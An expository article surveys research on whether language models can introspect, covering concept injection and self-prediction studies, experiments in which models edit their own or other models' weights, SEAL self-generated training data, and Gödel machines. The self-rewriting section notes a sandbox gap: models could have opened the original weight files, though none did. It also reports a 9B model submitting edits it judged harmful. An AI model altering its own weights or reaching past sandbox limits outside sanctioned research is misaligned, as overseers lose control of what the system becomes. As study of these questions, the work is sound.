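A language model can seem to have privileged access to its own workings when it is only inferring them from its output. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which Song and colleagues asked models about their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The answers followed the style of the text the model had just written, not the actual setting. A different model could infer the temperature from the same text, and models were no more accurate when judging their own text.

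Facts a model learned about itself in training can go out of date when an editor changes its weights, and what it infers from its own output adds little to what a log already contains. Access to its present state would be more valuable, because that could reveal a fault before it affects behaviour.

### Habits that nobody described to the model

Some models can describe habits they acquired from examples alone. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) cites work in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to make risk-seeking decisions. When asked, the models could describe this tendency.

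Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* that very small changes to a model can produce this ability. They used a rank-1 adapter, which multiplies one column of numbers by one row and adds the result to a table of weights. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, training then adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Adding a single fixed vector to the model's hidden states reproduced nearly all of the fine-tuning's effect on behaviour. The ability was specific to each task, and the model represented it separately for each one.

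Plunkett and colleagues ran a stricter test that excluded guesses based on common sense. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models learned to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a choice. The models then reported those weights accurately. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged that the reports might come from stored knowledge and not from observing a decision as it happened.

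A language model's reports about its own workings can alert an editor to a habit that training introduced by accident. However, someone who read the training examples might notice the same habit, and the reports do not identify the weights responsible for it.

### Predicting one's own answers

Researchers can separate privileged access from knowledge of past behaviour by comparing a model's predictions about itself with those of a second model trained on the same record of its behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict, without writing out any reasoning, properties of their own answers, such as whether the answer to a number puzzle would be even or odd, or what its second character would be. They then gave the models the puzzles separately and checked the predictions.

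Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour at first. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. In the main comparison, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o had trained on the same facts about Llama and was generally the stronger model.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a different model's answers, which changed its behaviour. Its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour, even though it had received no new examples of predictions. The model may partly compute its answer internally and then work out from it the property it was asked to predict. If so, it would have a self-model that stays current after an edit. But choosing between possible edits requires predictions about successors that do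 not exist yet, and the experiment tested predictions only after the change. The method also failed on longer outputs, such as stories.

Later comparisons have had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), found that models trained to explain their own computations did so better than other models, including more capable ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their answers with explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answers, and found that the models' own explanations were more useful for predicting what they would do next. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about themselves and about each other, and found that each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

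A model's advantage in explaining or predicting itself may come partly from similarity. Li, Guo and colleagues found that an explainer model did better the more closely it resembled the model it was explaining, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a study of judgements about language in which similarity explained most of the advantage. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it might predict itself best without inspecting its internal state. In that case, an editor could get equally good predictions from a near-identical copy. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable.

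### Concept injection

A more direct test changes the internal state and checks whether the model's report changes too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes such a method, concept injection, which he developed at Anthropic and first published in October 2025:

1. Find a pattern. Lindsey recorded a model's hidden state just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread". He then subtracted the average hidden state for the same request about other things, which left a vector $v$ representing bread.
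2. Inject it. While the model processed an unrelated prompt, he changed the hidden state $h$ at one layer to $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection.
3. Ask. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject thoughts, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.
4. Score. A second model checked that the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before it mentioned the concept, so that it could not infer the injection from its own words.

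Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At lower strengths, the model usually failed to detect the injection. At higher strengths, the concept took over its output or the text became garbled. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model said it detected nothing, then remarked that the ocean was calm.

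The model also did much worse when nobody told it what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

When a model detects only 20% of injections, its denial is weak evidence that none occurred. If half the trials contain an injection, 44% of its denials are wrong. Even a positive report could be unreliable outside the laboratory. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, if only one check in 100 involved a real disturbance, about one alarm in 16 would be genuine.

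### Replications in open models

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models whose weights are public, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent trials, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither gave any false alarms, but there were only 30 and 50 trials without an injection. Both models named the right concept in at most about 14% of trials at any layer.

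When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Correct names tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, the model reported an injection about as often but mentioned the right concept much less at the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that continued injection then pushes them towards the right word.

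*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces a mechanism that fits this account. In Gemma3-27B, certain internal features, which the paper calls gates, promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended mostly on different parts of the network.

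The same study found that a model's denials can come from learned reluctance. Developers often train models to refuse certain requests, which may also teach them to deny having thoughts. Removing the internal direction associated with refusal raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training one additional vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, without adding false alarms.

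The prompt also affects what a model reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) stopped the injection before they asked Qwen-32B about it. The model rarely reported anything, although its intermediate layers still carried a detectable signal. Macar and colleagues note that adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%.

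### Finding the altered sentence

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered models' hidden states at one of nine numbered sentences and asked the models to identify which one. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 was right 89.6% of the time when the researchers altered the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they altered a layer slightly later.

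The study also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden state just before the model answers. With first-layer injections, the probe was right 99.1% of the time. It scored 98.3% early in the model's training, when the model was still guessing, and 37.2% on an untrained network with random weights. An injection therefore leaves a trace that is easy to detect, and a model can learn to use it without any broad ability to inspect its own computation.

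### Could the reports be plausible guesses?

Singh and colleagues object that a model can pass these tests without monitoring its internal state. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden state becomes unusually large would also detect injections. They compare genuine introspection to the kind of reflection that 3-Lisp allows. Every language model uses its hidden states, but it may not have descriptions of them that it can act on.

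Researchers have used several controls to exclude simpler explanations:

| Simpler explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injection makes "yes" more likely in general | Inject a concept and ask unrelated questions whose answer is "no" | No increase in "yes" answers from Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) |
| Injection makes "yes" more likely for questions of this kind | Ask whether another model has received an injected thought | At many layers, as many "yes" answers as when the question was about the model itself (Lederman and Mahowald) |
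| The model reacts to anything unusual | Use the prompt to make the model obsessed with a concept, without an injection | Models often reported an injection (Singh and colleagues) |
| The model infers the answer from the text | In a related task, where models predict labels based on their own hidden states, give a classifier only the input | The classifier did as well as the models or better (Singh and colleagues) |

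Lederman and Mahowald also asked absurd questions. At one layer and injection strength that worked well, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say "yes" explains only part of the result at that layer.

Singh and colleagues also ran a test with an obsessive prompt, in which models chose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and Qwen-3-32B mostly chose "neither", though both had passed the simpler test. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on Lindsey's Claude models, which are not available outside Anthropic, and they do not claim that their results prove models cannot introspect. But if a report only shows that something is unusual,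 an editor can't tell from it whether to look for the cause in the prompt or the network.

Evidence about mechanisms can narrow the possibilities. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and which position it names. This is evidence that the reports depend on the internal state, but a detector built on the simple rule would also have such components. Training may also help when a model reports an internal signal accurately by relying on something correlated with it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that training on examples in which researchers had changed the signal itself reduced this problem.

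### Which representations a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for finding the concepts that a model is ready to mention, even if it never does. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls it the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

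The fraction measures how a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text affects the final hidden state at the same or a later position, $t'$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to say the highest-scoring words. The averaging separates concepts the model can generally put into words from concepts that happen to affect the output in one context.

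When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model read faulty code, the lens showed that the model had detected the bug. Such concepts appeared mainly in the middle layers. The results were mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they showed the next word of the output instead.

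These representations make up only a small part of what the model computes. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's output was still fluent, but it did poorly at complex reasoning. According to Anthropic, simple recall and correct grammar do not depend on them either. A model's reports are therefore more likely to help with a fault in its reasoning than with one in its grammar. The basic version of the lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word.

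The representations also influence behaviour. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations without any interruption, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

### What an editor can use

Suppose a model reports that it recommends risky investments too readily. An editor can use this as a hint about where to look and write test questions about investments to check whether the habit is real. If it is, the editor can add an instruction to the prompt and run the tests again. If the report was false, the editor has lost only the time spent on testing.

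Changing the weights requires more precise information: which weights produce the habit, how far to change them and what else they affect. None of these experiments has shown that a model can supply this information. In the test with nine sentences, OLMo identified a place in the text, not in the network, and the researchers had chosen the injection's layer and strength. Injections also alter a temporary state, whereas an edit to the weights affects every later task. Some systems therefore give a model tools for reading its hidden states before it edits its weights, rather than relying on unaided reports.

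## Editing the weights of a neural network, one's own included

In November 2026, two research groups reported a way to change a network's weights without training it. A language model reads the weights, works out which to change, and writes a short program that changes them. One group had a large model edit a much smaller one, and the other had a model edit itself.

### One model edits another

In the MIT blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. This small language model has about 800 million weights, and its developers warn that it can get stuck repeating the same reasoning without reaching an answer.

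According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, Astra could read and change the small model's weights in Python. It also had practice problems from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks and could run the small model in up to 50 rounds to see how an edit affected the answers. It could not use gradient descent, the usual training procedure. In a first batch of 96 answers, 85 reached the length limit of 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words).

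Astra traced the loops to layers 15 and 19. Both layers were adding a pattern, or direction, associated with repetition to the hidden state. Astra weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours. The scores rose on tests of mathematics and also on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions:

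| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (difficult mathematics problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers that reached the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Before the edit, the small model finished only about 7% of its MATH-500 answers, which limited its score. After the edit, it finished about 67%, and roughly seven in ten of those were correct. The model could already solve many of the problems, and the edit let it finish its answers.

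An attempt on a different model supports this explanation. Gemma 3 270M is also weak at mathematics, but it seldom loops. Astra's edits raised Gemma's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues concluded that this kind of editing can remove an obstacle to using abilities a model already has but cannot necessarily create new abilities.

### How unusual the skill is

The blog post also describes a test in which Astra read the 17,253 weights of a small network, without running any code, and correctly identified Breakout as the game the network played. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a good human researcher could do all of these tasks. The game networks have labelled inputs, such as "agent" and "moving objects", for each square of a grid. Three lines of Python can calculate which squares the network responds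 to most strongly, and the resulting picture is enough to identify several of the games. In Breakout, for example, the player's squares form a horizontal line at the bottom.

*Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) distinguishes reading weights unaided from editing them with code. Willison repeated one of the reading tests with a much smaller model running on his laptop, and it succeeded too. The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B is an example of editing with code, since Astra could run code and test its edits.

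Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing the complete logs of their eight experiments but finds the evidence uneven. Some results come from thousands of trials, and others from three or four correct answers on toy problems.

The AI researcher Fazl Barez told Hindustan Times that Astra probably has these skills only because its training included earlier experiments where people did the same things. Researchers had published methods for removing a direction from a network's weights before Astra did it. Astra may have combined a known technique with tests on this model, much as coding agents often make standard programming edits. The networks it edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

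### A session on one's own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave models their own weights to edit. They used four sizes of Qwen3.5, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights (2B, 4B, 9B and 27B), and called the procedure self-rewriting. Each session has four stages:

1. Diagnosis. The model answers 256 practice mathematics problems. It then receives the graded answers, along with figures on how many ran out of tokens or ended in repetition.
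2. Experiment. On each turn, the model explains its reasoning briefly and takes one action. It can run Python code that reads or replaces weights, have the network answer practice problems, or obtain the network's hidden states for texts of its choice.
3. Decision. The model submits its edit or withdraws it.
4. Evaluation. The researchers test a submitted edit on held-out problems.

The model can run its own code 200 times and the network 20 times, though each run of the network can cover many problems. The software blocks gradients, optimisers, other models and the internet. It also refuses edits to the first and last parts of the network, and edits that multiply a whole table of weights by one number, which would act like changing the sampling temperature. The instructions forbid the model from making itself stop early on every problem.

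The model that does the editing keeps running on its original weights. Each edit changes only the version being tested, so a bad edit cannot impair the reasoning behind the next one.

### The paired test

To find out whether an edit helps, the model can have both versions of the network answer the same problems with the same random seeds, the starting numbers for the random choices a model makes as it writes. Suppose there are $m$ problems and each version answers each problem $n$ times. Let $g^0_{ij}$ be 1 if the unedited version's answer number $j$ to problem $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $g^1_{ij}$ be the same for the edited version. The change on problem $i$, and the average change over all problems, are

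$$d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g^1_{ij} - g^0_{ij}\right), \qquad \hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i.$$

The test also reports a standard error, which indicates how far the average might be from the true effect by chance:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{\delta}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(d_i - \hat{\delta}\right)^2}.$$

Here is an invented example with four problems and two answers to each:

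| Problem | Right before the edit | Right after the edit | Change $d_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | −0.5 |

The average change is 0.25, an apparent gain of 25 percentage points. But the standard error is 0.32, so the edit might well be useless or harmful. With the same spread of results over 490 problems, the standard error would be about 0.03, and a gain of 25 points would almost certainly be real.

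Comparing the versions problem by problem prevents differences in difficulty from hiding the effect of the edit. Using the same seeds removes some of the randomness, but not all. Fan and colleagues found that even an unedited model, run twice with the same seed, can begin an answer the same way and then diverge. A single changed answer therefore does not prove that the edit caused the change.

### Weakening one direction

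The researchers supplied a small helper function for one kind of edit. Each layer of the network adds its output to the hidden state through tables of weights, called output matrices. If $W$ is one of these matrices and $u$ is a direction, written as a column of numbers with length 1, the helper replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W.$$

The row $u^{\top}W$ determines how much of the layer's output points along $u$. Multiplying it by $u$ gives that part of the output, and the edit subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of it. Suppose that

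$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

Then $u^{\top}W = (2,\ 3)$, because $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$ and $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3$. The edited matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} - 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.8 \\ 1.6 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

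For the input $(1, 0)$, the layer used to output $(2, 1)$ and now outputs $(1.4, 0.2)$. The edit has halved one pattern in the output, the part along $u$, from 2 to 1. The rest of the output, which is at right angles to $u$ along $(-0.8, 0.6)$, is still −1.

This is a rank-one change, the same form as the adapters that Bozoukov and colleagues trained. The calculation is simple once $u$ is known, but it is hard to find a direction whose removal stops the unwanted behaviour without damaging anything else.

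### How the 27B model found its edit

In the 27B model's first session, each answer could use up to 16,384 tokens, and tests took so long that the model ran only five. It found a looping answer whose hidden state returned to almost exactly the same values every 32 tokens, and it tried to weaken the direction that distinguished this answer from one that had finished. The edit helped on ten looping problems the model had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of 30, so the model withdrew it.

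The researchers then ran a session with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which made tests quicker. In the diagnosis, 80.5% of answers hit this limit, but nearly all those that finished were right. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but took too long to reach an answer. It compared the hidden states of finished and unfinished answers and edited the late layers, where the states differed most. Most of these edits made the results worse.

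After several failures, the model tested whether the habit formed earlier in the network. It calculated a new direction at layer 8 from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and removed 5% of it from two output matrices. Three tests of this edit showed gains of 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 points. Each later test included all the problems from the one before, so the results were not independent. Over the 39 different problems, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6%.

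The gain on held-out problems was much smaller. Fan and colleagues tested the edit on 490 of them, with eight answers to each and the full 16,384 tokens. They had fixed the evaluation method in advance. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. If the edit had no effect, a gain at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

Almost all of that gain came from answers that the edited version finished and the original did not. The edited version got 289 answers right that the original got wrong, and the original got 247 right that the edited version got wrong, a net gain of 42. The original had run out of tokens in 276 of the 289 cases, and the edited version had run out in 235 of the 247. These cases account for 41 of the net gain of 42 (276 − 235).

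### The largest gain

The researchers then added a check. After the 27B model chose an edit, the software tested it once on practice problems that the model could neither read nor use, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model could also try up to four edits in one run of the network. In the first eight sessions with these changes, it withdrew five times and submitted three edits. Two of the edits significantly raised the score on the 490 held-out problems from the original model's 57.2%, one to 61.3% and the other to 63.8%.

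Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. If the order were random, the scores of three edits would be in rising order one time in six. The results show that the model can find useful edits, but they are weak evidence of a process that keeps improving.

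Some of Qwen3.5's layers use linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a running summary. The best edit, which was also the simplest, added 0.5 to the time-step bias in each of these layers. This bias helps determine how quickly the summary fades. A faster fade might make it harder for a loop to sustain itself, but the gain does not prove that explanation.

Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit. The edited model solved one held-out problem on which the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering.

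The model could make this change without locating a fault in a particular layer. A search that raised and lowered a few settings across the whole network, testing each change, might have found the same edit. The edit based on the direction at layer 8 required far more self-inspection and gained only 1.1 points. Two edits are too few to establish a general rule, but they provide no evidence that a more detailed diagnosis leads to a larger improvement.

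### What each size of model did

The 27B model was the only one of the four sizes that improved itself. The researchers also gave every size a damaged copy of itself to repair:

| Session | Code runs that failed | Runs of the network | Paired tests | Hidden-state reads | Decision | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, own weights | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No edit | No edit to test |
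| 4B, own weights | 12% | 19 | 17 | 0 | Withdrew its edits | No edit to test |
| 9B, own weights | 37% | 20 | 18 | 1 | Submitted a harmful edit | 47.5% to 0.0% |
| 27B, own weights, 16,384 tokens | 25% | 7 | 5 | 2 | Withdrew its edit | No edit to test |
| 27B, own weights, 4,096 tokens | 12% | 20 | 15 | 5 | Submitted an edit that passed its tests | 57.2% to 58.3% |
| 2B, damaged copy | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No edit | No edit to test |
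| 4B, damaged copy | 63% | 20 | 12 | 1 | Submitted a useless edit | 0.0% to 0.0% |
| 9B, damaged copy | 31% | 18 | 17 | 0 | Submitted a useless edit | 0.0% to 0.0% |
| 27B, damaged copy | 8% | 12 | 9 | 2 | Submitted an edit that passed its tests | 0.0% to 33.0% |

The 2B model wrongly described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights", although it had just been given access to those weights.

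The 4B model correctly noticed that its answers ran out of tokens, but it guessed at the cause. In each of its 17 paired tests, the original version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end, after changing 240 tables of weights.

The 9B model mostly added random noise to its last layers. It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not detect a loss of accuracy. It concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, but submitted them anyway.

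Fan and colleagues attribute the 27B model's success more to the experiments it ran around an edit than to the edit itself. It looked at failures before proposing a change, used broader tests when early results seemed promising, and dropped edits that did badly. Much of this method was in the instructions, which every model received but the larger model followed better. They told each model to study its unfinished answers, test changes at several strengths, and keep an edit only if it helped on other problems.

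Token limits also complicate the comparison between sizes. With the same 16,384-token limit as the smaller models, the 27B model withdrew its edit. It first succeeded with the shorter limit, which the researchers did not try with the smaller models. The 4B and 9B models each ran more paired tests than the 27B model did in either session, so a lack of tests does not explain the smaller models' failures. All four models belong to one family, and the smaller ones had one complete session per task, so the pattern may not hold for other models or repeated sessions.

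### Repairing a damaged copy

A natural failure, such as looping, may have no cause that an edit can remove. If a model tries to fix one and fails, researchers cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the task was impossible. Fan and colleagues therefore planted a fault that they knew an edit could repair. In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of one output matrix in layer 30 with random numbers whose spread was 200 times that of the matrix's own weights. They told the model doing the editing only that some values in a copy of its weights were corrupt.

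The damaged copy solved none of the 64 diagnostic problems. The editor first suspected the earliest layers, but editing them did not help. It then divided the largest weight in each output matrix by the median weight, ignoring signs. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30 and no higher than 162.3 in any other matrix. The editor identified the right matrix but also believed that the damage was widespread. It wrote a rule that reduced every very large weight to 15 times the median, and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 others.

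The researchers tested each part of this repair separately on 200 held-out problems:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0.0% |
| All 20 matrices changed | 33.0% |
| Only the matrix the editor had named | 55.0% |
| Only the other 19 matrices | 0.5% |

The editor had found the fault but lost 22 points because it was wrong about the rest of the network. Its paired tests compared the network after the whole repair with a copy that solved nothing, so the repair looked successful. It would have had to test the change to layer 30 by itself to discover the mistake.

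The repair capped the random numbers, making them small enough for the rest of the network to work despite them, but it did not recover the original values. On six image benchmarks that the editor had never used, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which was 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy. On one of these, which required clicking on the right part of a screen, the copy succeeded on none of 100 screens before the repair and 89 after it, compared with 93 for the undamaged model.

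The fault was unusually easy to spot. When the researchers tried noise with 20 or 60 times the normal spread, the model stayed about as accurate as before, so they chose the only strength that broke it. Simply comparing large weights with typical ones might not reveal a subtler fault.

The model doing the editing also ran on undamaged weights. The damaged copy, which could not solve a single practice problem, would have had little chance of repairing itself. Anyone who can run the undamaged model already has a clean copy of the weights and could use it to replace the damaged one. The experiment tests whether a model can find a fault in a network like itself, but it does not show that a broken model can recover alone.

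The software did not stop the models from opening other files, which might have included the original weights. Fan and colleagues checked all 573 code runs in nine sessions, including all four repair sessions, and none had opened a weight file or a record of the damage.

### What the editor knew about itself

Every model in these experiments could read all of its weights and so had a complete description of itself, but the description was of little use without the ability to interpret it. While trying to repair a damaged copy of itself, the 9B model printed the spread of the weights in every matrix of one type. The damaged matrix had about eight times the spread of any other, but the model did not mention this.

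The 27B model interpreted such evidence better, but it still lacked a self-model that could reliably predict the effect of an edit. It predicted that changes would help in the late layers, where finished and unfinished answers differed most, but they mostly hurt. It used the hidden states to find candidate edits and paired tests to choose among them. Similarly, the six-legged robot tries gaits from a map and keeps one that works.

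The model also used tools to read its hidden states as tables of numbers, which another model could have read equally well. In every session the editor was a copy of the model under study, so the results cannot show whether a model has an advantage in editing its own weights rather than another model's. Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B suggests that a capable editor can manage without such an advantage.

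### Writing one's own training data

A model can also change its weights without reading any of them. The 2025 paper *Self-Adapting Language Models* describes a system called SEAL, in which a language model writes its own training data and a conventional optimiser makes the changes. Suppose the model has to learn the contents of a new article:

1. The model reads the article and writes a "self-edit". This might restate the facts as a list of questions and answers, and it can also specify settings for the training.
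2. Fine-tuning on this text changes the weights.
3. The system tests the updated model on a relevant task, such as answering questions about the article.
4. Reinforcement learning uses the result as a reward, so the model learns to write self-edits that lead to better scores.

If $D$ is the text that the model has written and $L$ is the error on that text, a basic training step changes the weights $\theta$ to

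$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta; D).$$

The gradient, $\nabla L$, measures how quickly the error rises as each weight increases, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has a single weight, 2, and should turn an input of 3 into 9. It outputs 6, so the squared error is 9 and the gradient is $2 \times (6 - 9) \times 3 = -18$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the new weight is 2.18 and the output rises to 6.54. The same calculation works for billions of weights at once and doesn't require knowing what any of them does.

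SEAL's model therefore needs different knowledge from Fan and colleagues' editor. It has to know which text will teach it something, and it learns this from the scores of its updated versions, without diagnosing a fault in its weights. The new article may also give the model information it didn't have before. In the mathematics experiments with Qwen3.5, by contrast, direct editing mainly helped the models finish answers they could already work out.

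Direct editing needs only the equipment for running a model, while fine-tuning also needs equipment for training one. Fan and colleagues point out that each of their edits is a short piece of code that a person can read, compare with others and undo. But a person who understands an instruction to add 0.5 to a bias in every linear-attention layer may still need tests to learn how it affects the model's answers.

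## Proving that a rewrite is an improvement

A test measures an edit only on the problems it contains, but a mathematical proof can cover situations the system has not yet met. Schmidhuber (2003) relies on proof in *Gödel Machines*, which describes a machine that may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

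### What the machine starts with

The initial program has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Besides the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, they describe:

- The hardware. These axioms specify how each instruction changes the machine's memory. One might state that the instruction pointer, which marks the current place in the program, goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere.
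- The initial program. The axioms give the exact contents of memory at the start, including the code of the proof searcher.
- The environment. They state what the designer knows about how the world reacts to the machine's outputs, even if this is only a range of possibilities.
- Rewards and costs. One axiom might add 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input arrives.
- Utility. This is the quantity the machine should maximise, typically its expected total reward over the rest of its life.

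The machine can hold its own code among its axioms for the same reason that a quine can print itself. It can also observe itself with an instruction that reads part of its memory and records the contents as a timestamped theorem. This fails for values that change during the reading, such as the instruction pointer, whose value the machine may have to deduce from the code.

### How the proof search runs

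Programs called proof techniques write the proofs. They can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or propose a replacement program, but they cannot insert an invalid step. If there are $K$ possible instructions, a technique $w$ with $l$ instructions has probability $P(w) = K^{-l}$, which favours short techniques. In phase $i$ of the search, the machine runs every technique whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$, for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps each. It then starts the next phase with twice as much time.

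Suppose there are only two possible instructions. A technique 10 instructions long has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, it finishes in phase 20, which takes at most about a million steps in total. A technique 100 instructions long that also needs 1,000 steps doesn't finish until phase 110, which can take $1.3 \times 10^{33}$ steps, or up to 40 million billion years on a computer that runs a billion steps a second.

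Schmidhuber proves that the search has the best possible order of complexity, meaning that as problems get harder, its running time stays within a constant factor of the best technique's. In this example, however, that factor is astronomical. The machine may later reduce it by rewriting its proof searcher, but it must find the first proof with the original, slow searcher.

### The condition for switching

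The machine replaces its program at time $t$ if it has proved that

$$u(\text{switch at } t) > u(\text{keep searching at } t),$$

where $u$ is the expected utility. Suppose that switching to program A now would earn 100 points over the rest of the machine's life. If it searched for another hour instead, it would find program B and earn 105 points, even after paying for the hour. The inequality is then false for A, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. The machine therefore does not grab the first small improvement when waiting would be better.

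Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal, meaning that it is better than waiting for any alternative the current searcher would produce later. There might still be a much better program that the searcher would never find. Errors in the axioms can also lead to false conclusions. If an axiom wrongly states that a robot's battery lasts ten hours, the machine can prove that a longer route is worthwhile and then run out of power halfway.

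The inequality compares two futures of the same machine, so the proof has to start from an exact description of that machine. A rough self-model was enough for the Cornell robot because it needed only a gait that worked reasonably well, but if a Gödel machine's description of itself is missing one line, a valid proof could apply to a different program. The machine does not have to calculate either utility exactly, as long as it can prove which is larger.

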